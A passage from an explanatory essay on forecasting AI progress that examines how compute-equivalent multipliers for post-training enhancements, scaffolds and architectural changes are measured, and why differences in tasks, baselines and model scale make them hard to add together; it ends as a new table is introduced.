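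Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms of elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If algorithmic progress is "scale-free", efficiency affects capability only through its product with training compute, so a 1% rise in either has the same effect. This symmetry fails in the table because the multiplier grows as C^0.2. A 1% rise in compute therefore raises effective compute by about 1.2%, while a 1% rise in the multiplier from a better technique raises it by only 1%. Studies of how capability responds to compute would then give the wrong value for how it responds to better methods.

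A single measurement, such as the 3.2x in the table's first row, cannot show whether a technique's multiplier is constant or changes with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one test would be enough for a technique already known to have a constant multiplier, while a scale-dependent one needs tests at many sizes. Gundlach and colleagues found both kinds of technique in their experiments on pretraining methods.

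### Lower bounds and extrapolations

Many published multipliers are lower bounds on m, not estimates of it. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues report a CEG above 20. That figure depends on which models were available to compare. If GPT-3 had been half as large and still lost, the reported CEG would have been lower even though Toolformer performed the same. Google's PaLM models came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. Comparing two of these models can only give a bound of about 8, 9 or 67, and Davidson and colleagues report CEGs of 9 and 67 for chain-of-thought prompting on PaLM.

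Lower bounds of 20 and 9 on the multipliers for two enhancements imply a combined multiplier above 180 only if neither enhancement changes the value of the other. If they overlap, the combined multiplier may be lower. Even without overlap, 180 is a lower bound, and adding it to a central estimate for pretraining efficiency gives a total that is neither a lower bound nor a central estimate. A published bound can also exceed the true multiplier if the large plain model was trained inefficiently.

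Extrapolation can replace a bound with a single estimate, but the estimate may be much less reliable. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. On the MATH benchmark, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so the CEG was above 67. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the plain PaLM models' scores, they got 1,700. With majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer, they got 1.2 million. They thought some of these figures were implausibly high and attributed this to the straight-line fit. A ledger could therefore list the same fine-tuning result as 1.8 or 3.2 OOMs, depending on whether it used the bound or the extrapolation.

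Testing larger models does not avoid this problem, because any enhancement that improves the largest plain model takes it beyond the measured range. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a study of the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, joins the baseline's measured results with straight segments and uses them to find the compute at which the baseline would match the new procedure. Beyond the last result, it continues the slope of the nearest segment. If the new procedure beats the baseline at the largest size tested, its multiplier there depends on this extrapolation. Forecasts are usually about the largest models, so they most need the multiplier at that end of the range, where there is the least direct evidence for it.

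The slope matters more the further the results are extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues trained language models with fewer than 30 million parameters, projected the difference between old and new methods to the much larger training runs of 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360x (3.5 OOMs). When they changed the gap between the old and new designs' slopes (the exponents of their scaling laws) by 25%, the estimate ranged from 485x to 35,860x (2.7 to 4.6 OOMs), even with the curve fixed at a loss measured within the range of their experiments. When they didn't fix the curve there, the estimate ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x (1.2 to 6.3 OOMs).

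A lower bound in the ledger should keep its "more than" sign, and so should the total. An extrapolated figure should come with the range that plausible slopes would give. If that range is wider than the rest of the ledger combined, the total depends mostly on which curve was chosen for the extrapolation.

### When an approximate sum is good enough

Forecasters can fairly reply that no real technique meets these conditions exactly, and that a total can be useful anyway. If an enhancement is worth 4x on some tasks and 6x on others, using 5x for all of them causes an error of at most 0.1 OOMs, which hardly matters in a total of 5 OOMs. Larger differences may also average out when enhancements are combined. A calculator helps with arithmetic, a browser with facts, and a code interpreter with programming, so together they may raise performance fairly evenly even though no single one does.

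The best evidence for a single scale comes from Ho and colleagues. They gave each of 179 AI models one capability number and used it to predict the model's scores on 38 benchmarks. The predictions explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The same number predicts METR's time horizons well. Cunningham and colleagues add that capability on such a scale has risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. That makes the slope problem less severe for a broad index than for any one test.

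This is a good reason to think that "more capable in general" means something, but it is weaker support for adding post-training gains to compute. The models in the data are mostly finished products, and developers have tended to increase compute and improve post-training together. If the two always rise together, one number can predict scores well even if each would have a different effect alone. The exceptions also weaken the case for adding them. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Ho and colleagues also assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, because they had too little data to check.

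Averaging cancels errors only when some estimates are too high and others too low. If researchers tend to publish tests on which their technique does well, every multiplier is too high, and including more of them makes the total less accurate. The same happens if enhancements generally overlap.

An experiment could settle whether the violations are small. Researchers would train plain models of at least four sizes, each as efficiently as possible, with both an old and a new pretraining recipe. They would then test every model with and without the enhancement on a wide set of tasks chosen in advance. The spread of m across tasks, sizes and recipes would show how far each condition fails. A stricter check would estimate m from half the tasks and the smaller models, then use fᵢ(kmC) to predict the remaining scores. If the predictions were typically within, say, 0.2 OOMs, the sum would be good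 enough for most forecasts at those sizes. Davidson and colleagues call for similar controlled experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish efficiency estimates at several scales.

Forethought knows of no work that gives a clean function from training compute to CEG for reinforcement learning, now among the most important kinds of post-training. It says such a study would be hard because reinforcement learning comes after many other choices about data and training, which researchers would have to vary or hold fixed. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may also be that models get better at tasks unlike the ones they trained on, and there is no agreed measure of that. Until there is one, forecasters can test a multiplier for reinforcement learning on particular benchmarks, but they have to assume that it applies to capability in general.

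## Comparing gains measured on different tasks

One technique can have very different multipliers on tests that look alike. A well-documented case is Minerva, Google's fine-tuned version of PaLM. Ordinary text cleaning strips out much of the mathematical notation in scientific papers, and Google's improved procedure kept it. The estimates for MATH, 1,700x and 1.2 million with majority voting, are the highest of those that Davidson and colleagues made on four benchmarks:

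| Benchmark | Content | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 1,700x | 1,200,000x |
| OCWCourses | university science and mathematics problems | 67x | 2,400x |
| GSM8K | school-level word problems | 5x | 6x |
| MMLU-STEM | multiple-choice science and mathematics questions | 5x | 12x |

The multiplier for fine-tuning is 340 times as large on MATH as on GSM8K, a difference of 2.5 OOMs. With majority voting, the difference grows to 5.3 OOMs. The multipliers still differ widely without the straight-line fit that Davidson and colleagues blamed for their implausibly high figures. On MATH and OCWCourses, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so the multiplier is above 67. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the middle-sized Minerva did slightly worse than a PaLM with nine times its compute, so the multiplier is below 9.

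MATH and GSM8K both test mathematics, so sorting the tests by subject would not help. The gap may be partly because MATH problems are full of formulas while GSM8K problems are in everyday prose, so a model that has learned the notation gains more on MATH. Plain PaLM models also improved slowly on MATH as they grew, which means that a given gain in score there translates into a larger compute multiplier.

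The gains from InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, varied even more between tasks. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. When human judges compared answers to instructions, the two steps together improved results as much as increasing training compute by more than 3,900x. Davidson and colleagues call this figure overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning optimised for human preference. The smallest InstructGPT also beat a GPT-3 model 130 times its size on a test of truthfulness and two tests of summarising, but InstructGPT showed little or no gain on many other language tests.

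The third case is LATS, a scaffold that has a model try out actions, reflect on its failures and search through possible next steps. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Davidson and colleagues assume that GPT-4 took ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, so LATS is worth more than 10x on this task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, LATS scored 71 and an earlier scaffold, ReAct, scored 32. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 15 points without either scaffold. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the 39-point gain is worth 10^(39/15), or about 400x. That rate comes from two models, and OpenAI has not published the compute of either.

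Even the 10x gain on HumanEval may have little to do with the design of LATS. *AI Agents That Matter* reports that three simple baseline agents outperformed many complex ones on HumanEval at much lower cost. Calling a model several times can raise its accuracy without any elaborate search.

### What an average would mean

The ledger needs one number per technique, and averaging gains across tasks gives different numbers depending on the average used. For Minerva's fine-tuning, the arithmetic mean of the four multipliers is about 444x (2.6 OOMs) and the geometric mean is about 41x (1.6 OOMs). The median could be anywhere between the two middle values, 5x and 67x (0.7 to 1.8 OOMs).

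The arithmetic mean is the average multiplier for someone who trains a separate plain model to match Minerva on each test. MATH alone accounts for 96% of it, and without MATH the mean falls to 26x. Someone who wants one plain model to match Minerva on all four tests needs the largest multiplier, 1,700x. The median describes a typical test on the list, though four tests are too few to estimate it precisely.

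The geometric mean averages the OOMs, which seems natural for a ledger, but it equals the compute needed to match the total score only in a special case. Suppose plain models gain bᵢ points per OOM on test i. An enhancement with multiplier mᵢ then adds bᵢ log mᵢ points, while M times the compute adds bᵢ log M. The two give the same total over all tests when

log M = Σ bᵢ log mᵢ / Σ bᵢ.

If every test has the same slope, M is the geometric mean. Otherwise, tests whose scores rise more slowly with compute get less weight. If scores on MATH rose a quarter as fast per OOM as scores on the other three tests, M would be about 17x instead of 41x.

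All these averages also depend on which tests are included. Adding four tests on which the fine-tuning made no difference would lower the geometric mean from 41x to 6.4x, even though Minerva itself would be the same. The averages summarise the effect of a technique for improving scientific reasoning on four tests of scientific reasoning, so none of them is a multiplier for general capability.

It is better to combine the scores first and convert to compute once. A forecaster could use the common scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks to estimate one capability number for the plain model and another for the enhanced one, then calculate how much compute would close the gap. A single test on which scores barely rise with compute could no longer produce a factor of a million. The forecaster would still have to choose benchmarks that represent the abilities in question.

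### Why published multipliers tend to be high

Researchers usually test a technique on the tasks they built it for, and Davidson and colleagues warn that this inflates their CEG estimates. They also point out that they can calculate a CEG only when a paper compares the enhanced model with larger models that lack the technique, and that researchers are more likely to include this comparison when it makes their technique look good. Techniques that compare poorly with extra compute may therefore never get a CEG estimate.

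More pretraining usually helps across many tasks, including those that a post-training enhancement targets, but the enhancement may not help with other tasks. Toolformer was worth more than a 20x increase in training compute on tests of facts and arithmetic, but it showed no significant gain in translation, even though it could call a translation system.

The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting fell sharply when it was measured on other tasks. The original experiments with PaLM gave multipliers of 9x or more on several tasks. Davidson and colleagues then used another company's models and eight other datasets, and got multipliers of 1.2x to 2x, excluding one meaningless result. The change of tasks explains only part of the drop. The larger PaLM models had also trained on too little text for their size, which made scaling alone look less effective and so raised the original multipliers.

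Broader data show the same unevenness. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks and estimated the scores that the best post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute. Base models were already close to those scores on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below them on the hardest MATH problems and on a test of following instructions. As new models came out, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising in mathematics but stayed fairly stable on four of the other five tests.

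Zhang and colleagues also looked for common factors behind the scores. Three factors explained about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. This supports the idea that compute improves one general ability. It also suggests that models differ in ways that more compute would not reproduce, and gains from those differences have no natural equivalent in compute.

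After a gain in mathematics, a forecaster can reasonably expect gains in other fields, but the size of the first gain is poor evidence for the size of the others. The argument for broad multipliers is that a narrow technique may belong to a general family. Developers who train a verifier for mathematics can train another for biology, and a model that calls a calculator can learn to call other software. Davidson and colleagues make this point, and they consider chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting fairly general already. But each new field requires its own work. The process supervision described earlier relied on 800,000 human judgements of single reasoning steps, and developers can't automatically convert those into judgements about biology.

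### The "average task"

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, needed a single number anyway. If a developer releases a model's weights or a thief steals them, other people can keep improving the model for years, and a risk assessment should allow for that. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos therefore tried to estimate the combined gain from all known enhancements at different dates. They adjusted each multiplier to an "average task", defined as "the hypothetical mean task" that matters for forecasting risk.

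They grouped the benchmarks by type and chose five types as most relevant to risk: question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding and collections of many tests. As a rough rule, an enhancement that helped with only one type counted for a fifth of its multiplier, one that helped with two counted for two fifths, and so on. For example, WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can use a web browser, had a multiplier above 15 on one question-answering test and above 220 on another. They settled on 20 for question answering, assumed that browsing would help somewhat elsewhere, and multiplied by two fifths to get 8.

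This rule is close to an arithmetic mean. An enhancement worth 20x on two types of task and nothing on the other three has an arithmetic mean of 8.6x but a geometric mean of 3.3x. The rule also gives wrong results for small gains. An enhancement worth 4x on one type and nothing on the other four would count as 0.8x, as if it made the model worse.

Lifland and colleagues did not apply the rule consistently, and they call their adjustments ad hoc. For LATS, they had figures of about 20x on HumanEval and 400x on HotpotQA, and chose 20x. For InstructGPT, their figures ranged from no gain to more than 3,900x, and they considered 30x "roughly fair". After also guessing how well the enhancements combine, they estimated growth of about one order of magnitude a year, and asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

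In the paper's defence, most of its adjustments lower the published figure, which is the right direction if papers select favourable tests. The paper also states each guess, so a critic can replace the 30x with another number and see what changes. A forecaster who copies the largest multiplier from an abstract makes the same judgement without showing it.

They caution, however, that the average task is not well defined and that their method might overestimate the gain on typical tasks. They cite Minerva's result on MATH as an unrepresentative example. They advise forecasters interested in a specific domain to study benchmarks from that domain as far as possible, and tentatively recommend that future work focus on trends in raw performance instead of the CEG.

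### Scaffolds on a public leaderboard

Multipliers for scaffolds are especially scarce, because a plain model cannot attempt many of the tasks that agents perform. Comparing one scaffold with another avoids this problem. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues made such comparisons in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), using data from the leaderboard that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* introduced. They covered 18 models from four developers and eight benchmarks, including software engineering, web browsing, scientific programming and customer service. Many of the models had run on the same benchmark with two scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and one designed for that benchmark. The leaderboard records accuracy and the cost of running the model.

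In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to the specialised one made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with inference prices, which fall about tenfold a year at constant performance, and conclude that a change of scaffold can be worth roughly two years of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a range of 5x to 10x a year, and at 5x the change would be worth nearly three years. But the 100x is a saving in the cost of using a model, and it does not mean that the model with the worse scaffold would catch up if its developer trained it with 100 times the compute. It therefore cannot be counted as 2 OOMs of training compute.

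The effects varied by benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis from scientific papers, the specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a test of general assistance that often requires web searches, another specialised scaffold improved some models and made others worse. Two models picked at random had only a 58% chance of keeping their order after the switch, close to the 50% expected by chance. Using a single multiplier assumes that scaffolds help consistently on every benchmark, as they did on ScienceAgentBench. Gundlach and colleagues found that roughly as many scaffold changes had mixed effects as had uniform benefits.

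These results are measured against one general-purpose scaffold. The other scaffolds would have looked much better against a baseline without tools. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere. But a controlled experiment confirms that the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal on GAIA. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds on the same questions, and changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points.

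*Just a Wrapper?* also reports that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do, after controlling for price and benchmark. Studies of coding benchmarks seem to show the opposite. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Among the models and scaffolds that developers had tried in several combinations, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tests three models under three scaffolds. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, but one model used twice as many tokens per solved problem under one scaffold as under another.

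Cost explains part of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues measure accuracy at a given price, so a wasteful scaffold does badly in their analysis even if it eventually solves the problem. The disagreement also depends on the benchmark. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed data from the same leaderboard and estimated how closely model rankings would match between two scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one where agents reproduce published research, with wide uncertainty around both.

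Bulut's result is the most encouraging for adding a scaffold term to effective compute. If the pairing of model and scaffold accounts for only 5% of the variation, a scaffold raises most models' ability by a similar amount on that benchmark. If ability there also rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, the scaffold has roughly the same multiplier for each model. But the pairing still had a statistically clear effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold, while GPT-4o scored 26% with that scaffold and 38% or 39% with two others. We could also infer little about GAIA from a multiplier measured on SWE-bench Verified.

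### Only the tasks that matter

Someone forecasting when AI will automate AI research doesn't need an average task, and can ignore the fact that Toolformer got no better at translation. But AI research is itself a mixture of tasks. Researchers write and debug code, but they also decide which experiments should get scarce chips and judge whether a surprising result is real.

Benchmarks cover work with easily checked answers much better than work with answers that are harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these areas, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with answers that are harder to check. Newer multipliers were also measured on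 similar tasks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain from early reasoning models at around 10x on three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in science.

The mixture of tasks matters most when a milestone requires all of them. Suppose a plain model would need 10^27 FLOP to code well enough to replace a research engineer, and the same amount to choose experiments well enough. An enhancement is worth 1,000x for coding and 5x for choosing experiments. The enhanced model needs 10^24 FLOP for the first task and 2 × 10^26 for the second, so it reaches the milestone at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a gain of 5x. Using the geometric mean of the two gains, 71x, would make the milestone seem more than an order of magnitude closer than it is.

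A task-specific total is sound when every factor in it, including the one for pretraining efficiency, comes from the tasks that the conclusion is about. A forecaster cannot measure progress in programming by multiplying a pretraining gain in predicting ordinary text by a post-training gain on programming tests. The forecaster should choose the tests before seeing how well the enhancement does, and should use tests on which models without the enhancement still improve with compute. If the work has several essential parts, each part needs its own total.

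With Minerva's estimates, for example, a tenfold increase in training compute and the fine-tuning together multiply effective compute by 17,000 on MATH and 50 on GSM8K, if the multipliers stay the same at the larger scale. Each total can be right for its own test, so a forecaster can publish both. A reader interested in competition mathematics can then use the MATH total without assuming anything about school arithmetic.

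Even within a single subject, gains measured on one model may not carry over to another. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 post-training runs on two small base models, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Among rarely solved problems, runs from the same base model largely improved on the same ones, but the correlation between the two base models was only 0.25.

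## Comparing gains measured from different baselines and model sizes

A multiplier compares an improved system with another system at some amount of compute. Forecasters who copy only the number lose this context, even though a different comparison system or amount of compute can change the multiplier a great deal. For example, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used early machine translation tests to estimate the gain from the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They estimated a gain of more than 20x by comparing a small transformer, which took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, with a rival that took 7.7 × 10^19. They estimated more than 50x by comparing a larger transformer with an ensemble, a group of models that answer jointly. The ensemble took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, partly because its developers had to train every member.

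Gains can be multiplied together when each is measured against the system that the previous gain produced. If system B has a 4x gain over system A, and system C has a 3x gain over B, then C has a 12x gain over A, provided that neither gain changes with scale. If the 3x was measured against A or an older system instead, 12x is not the gain between any two of the systems. Ledgers often multiply gains with mismatched baselines like this. Their efficiency factor compares a new pretraining recipe with an old one, while their post-training factor compares a tuned model with a raw one, often a small model from another company.

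### How the transformer's lead grows with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's gain over an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), at several model sizes. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million on the same collection of web text. They then compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

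A transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP did as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the gain was 26x. The fitted curves explain the growth. Above a floor of 1.9, which the analysis assumes no model can beat, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. By the formula for a scale-dependent multiplier, every OOM of compute therefore adds 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39 OOMs, to the transformer's lead. Starting from 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP, this gives roughly 10,000x at 2 × 10^23, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as the frontier of compute in 2025. They add about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and reach a total of 21,400x. (They later revised some figures. The gain at the smallest scale became 7.9x, and the total for 2023 fell from 6,930x to the 3,360x given earlier.)

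Two changes account for 91% of the orders of magnitude in the 21,400x gain. Switching from LSTMs to transformers, scaled the way developers first scaled them, contributes 846x. "Chinchilla" scaling, which trains smaller models on more text for the same compute, contributes just under 10x. The gain from Chinchilla scaling falls and then rises as compute grows. By the paper's formula, it is about 2.6x at 10^16 FLOP, almost nothing at 10^19 and about 7x at 10^23, so testing it only at 10^19 FLOP would have made it look useless.

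Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested had small effects. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function was worth 1.17x and a newer way of encoding word order 1.44x. When they removed four later improvements from the transformer at once, the exponent only fell from 0.093 to 0.089, so the two curves are nearly parallel. This is the study's strongest support for using a single number, since it suggests that many improvements have nearly the same multiplier at every scale. But if the small difference in slope is real, it would add a factor of about 2.3 over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

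The large totals depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, five OOMs short of 10^23, and that the amount of scale dependence might itself change with scale. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further, because the multiplier depends on how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. On these figures, the LSTM would need about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, ten OOMs more than the largest LSTM in the experiments. Even the 26x figure requires an LSTM trained with nearly 10^18 FLOP, while by Epoch AI's account the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17.

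The measured gain also depends on how well researchers tune the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues started with settings from a strong 2017 LSTM, then switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. This lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If their fitted curve holds for a model this small, that one change was worth about 8x in compute, more than the transformer's entire advantage over the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find better LSTM settings, and there is little published work on how LSTMs scale.

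There is stronger evidence that the transformer's lead grows with compute than there is for how large it becomes. The lead grew within or close to the measured range, and an earlier study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that the lead is much larger at 10^23 FLOP than at 10^15, but should not count 4.3 OOMs as a measured gain.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

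Gundlach and colleagues calculate how fast a developer's algorithms would seem to improve if it trained the same design, a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, every year with about 4.2 times as much compute as the year before. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency multiplier would grow by about 63% a year, because the transformer's lead grows with scale. Measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the multiplier would stay at 2x.

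Both descriptions of these models are correct, but they give different totals for effective compute. Measured against LSTMs, effective compute grows 4.2 × 1.63 = 6.8x a year, or about 2,200x in four years. Measured against dense transformers, it grows 4.2x a year, or about 310x in four years. A forecaster can safely use the higher total if they also use LSTMs to estimate the performance 2,200x would produce, since LSTMs gain less from each order of magnitude of compute. Looking up 2,200x on a curve fitted to transformers would overstate the developer's effective compute by a factor of seven.

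The example also shows why a ledger cannot always treat compute and algorithms as separate trends. If the developer's compute stopped growing, its 63% annual gain from algorithms would stop too. A forecaster who projected the two separately would set compute growth to zero but wrongly assume that the algorithmic gain continued.

Forethought regards the importance of scale-dependent algorithms as only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a bad guide to the future. The old trend could continue if developers keep finding designs whose advantage grows with compute. But we can't tell from a rate measured against a fixed old baseline whether they have found any recently.

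### An experiment at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort improvements into those that need large amounts of compute and those that help at every scale. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million parameters, changing one component at a time. They then counted how many training steps each version needed to reach the unmodified model's final loss. Two of the changes simplify attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate each token to others. They also tested layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, rotary encoding, which represents word order, and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory.

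| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| The last three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two attention changes "compute-dependent" because they hurt the smaller model and had little net effect on the larger one. They call the other three "compute-independent", yet the combined gain from those three fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), published in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes the same experiment but gives only the 3.5x figure. A forecaster who applied that figure to a model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards,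 would overestimate the gain by nearly a factor of two.

The experiment is too limited to show what happens at the frontier. It tested only two model sizes, too few to reveal the shape of a curve, and its runs lasted 50,000 steps, whereas a full-size model would need about 600,000 to finish learning. Some of the figures also conflict. With sparse attention, the larger model reached a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.42 against 3.54), so by the study's definition its gain should be at least 1x, not 0.96x. Josephson adds that the team measured only pretraining loss, not post-training, where scale may have quite different effects.

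### Post-training on small and large models

Many post-training techniques work only on models that are already fairly capable. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger PaLM models more, that solved examples in the prompt did little for small models, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Epoch AI's newsletter similarly argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback and training models to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. A multiplier measured on small models could therefore be far too low for large ones.

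However, the benefit may not keep growing with model size. In the second model family Davidson and colleagues examined, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting did not noticeably increase between 52 and 175 billion parameters on seven of the eight datasets. The growth they saw in PaLM may be limited to the range of sizes at which models first learn to reason in steps.

Learning from a stronger model, by contrast, helps weak models most. Microsoft's Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. The difference in their training compute is unknown, but Davidson and colleagues put it between 4x and 24x and estimated the gain at about 10x. The strongest model cannot gain this way, because it has no better teacher. If a student can at best match its teacher, and the teacher is a plain model trained with T FLOP,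 then a student trained with C FLOP can gain no more than T/C. With a teacher at 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 100x for a student at 10^23, 10x at 10^24 and 1x at 10^25.

So the 10x could be right in a forecast of how soon a small company will catch up, but wrong in a forecast of when the leading company will reach some new ability. But a leading company may also have a larger model that it finds too expensive to sell, and can use it to teach the one it releases, though the larger model still limits the gain. Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter that there is some chance OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5 in this way.

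For reinforcement learning, the widest test across model sizes comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Let L be the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, N its number of parameters and X the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Their results fit

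log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N).

Here E(N) sets the starting level for a model of size N, and k(N) is the rate at which errors fall as reinforcement learning continues. K and N₀ are constants. For small models, k rises almost in proportion to size, but for models much larger than N₀ it levels off near K. In the experiments, this became clear above 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it held for both base models and models already tuned to follow instructions.

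Tan and colleagues did not convert these gains into training compute, but a conversion could assume that errors of models without reinforcement learning fall in proportion to C^−b as training compute C grows. Each tenfold increase in X would then add k(N)/b OOMs to the multiplier. A multiplier measured on a model with 1.5 billion parameters would be too low for a model with 32 billion, but a multiplier measured at 32 billion might still be nearly right at 72 billion. This is encouraging for forecasters who measure on large models, but only for mathematics. Scores on programming and science tests barely improved, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

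The number of parameters may also be the wrong measure of scale. Tan and colleagues varied only size, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the rate of improvement depends mainly on the amount of pretraining text and less on size. A small model trained on more text and a large model trained on less could therefore take the same compute to train but benefit differently from reinforcement learning. In that case, the multiplier would be a function of training compute only if developers always divided compute between size and text in the same way.

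### Raw models and tuned models

A raw base model is usually a weak comparator, because it tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. InstructGPT shows how much this matters. When human judges compared answers, a good prompt improved GPT-3 by more than a 130-fold increase in size. Fine-tuning on demonstrations was worth more than another 30x, and reinforcement learning from human feedback more than another 130x. The figure of 3,900x that Davidson and colleagues report covers the last two steps only. The same evidence can yield three different multipliers for the finished model:

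| Comparator | InstructGPT's gain in human preference |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-3 | more than 500,000x |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt | more than 3,900x |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt, fine-tuned on demonstrations | more than 130x |

The two larger figures multiply gains from separate comparisons and assume that each gain holds at model sizes nobody tested. They differ by 2.1 OOMs only because one is measured from the model before the prompt is added and the other from the model after. Stronger baselines lower other estimates too. Davidson and colleagues estimate that letting a model write and check its own programming puzzles gives a gain of more than 22x over a model with no fine-tuning for programming, but they expect a smaller gain over a more competitive baseline.

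The starting point can also determine whether a technique works at all. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) applies the same reinforcement learning to base models, well-tuned models and badly tuned ones. One 7-billion-parameter base model started at 3.5%, compared with 28.8% for its well-tuned version, and learned successfully, though late. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model started at 0.3% and largely failed to learn, reaching only 7.0% even with more informative rewards. A multiplier for this training would depend on the model's size, its earlier tuning and how the two interact.

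Post-training gains should sometimes be measured from a base model. If the pretraining estimate describes base models, the post-training estimate has to start from one too, or the total will omit part of the gain. A projection from a finished product, such as GPT-4 in the earlier case, can count only further gains. If post-training gives today's best model a 30x gain in effective compute over its base model, and that gain will be 90x for the best model in two years, the projection should include only the 3x increase.

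### Restating each factor

Before collecting multipliers, a forecaster should choose one baseline and one amount of compute. For a projection from the present, the natural baseline is the best current model with the post-training and tools its developer already uses. The amount of compute should match that of the models in the forecast.

If a published comparator is weaker than the chosen baseline, the forecaster can divide the multiplier by the gain from the comparator to the baseline, measured on the same test. This is how 3,900x over a prompted GPT-3 becomes 130x over a fine-tuned one. Moving a multiplier to another scale takes measurements at three or more sizes. Where these measurements do not exist, the honest entry is "not comparable". Some of the gains discussed so far would look like this:

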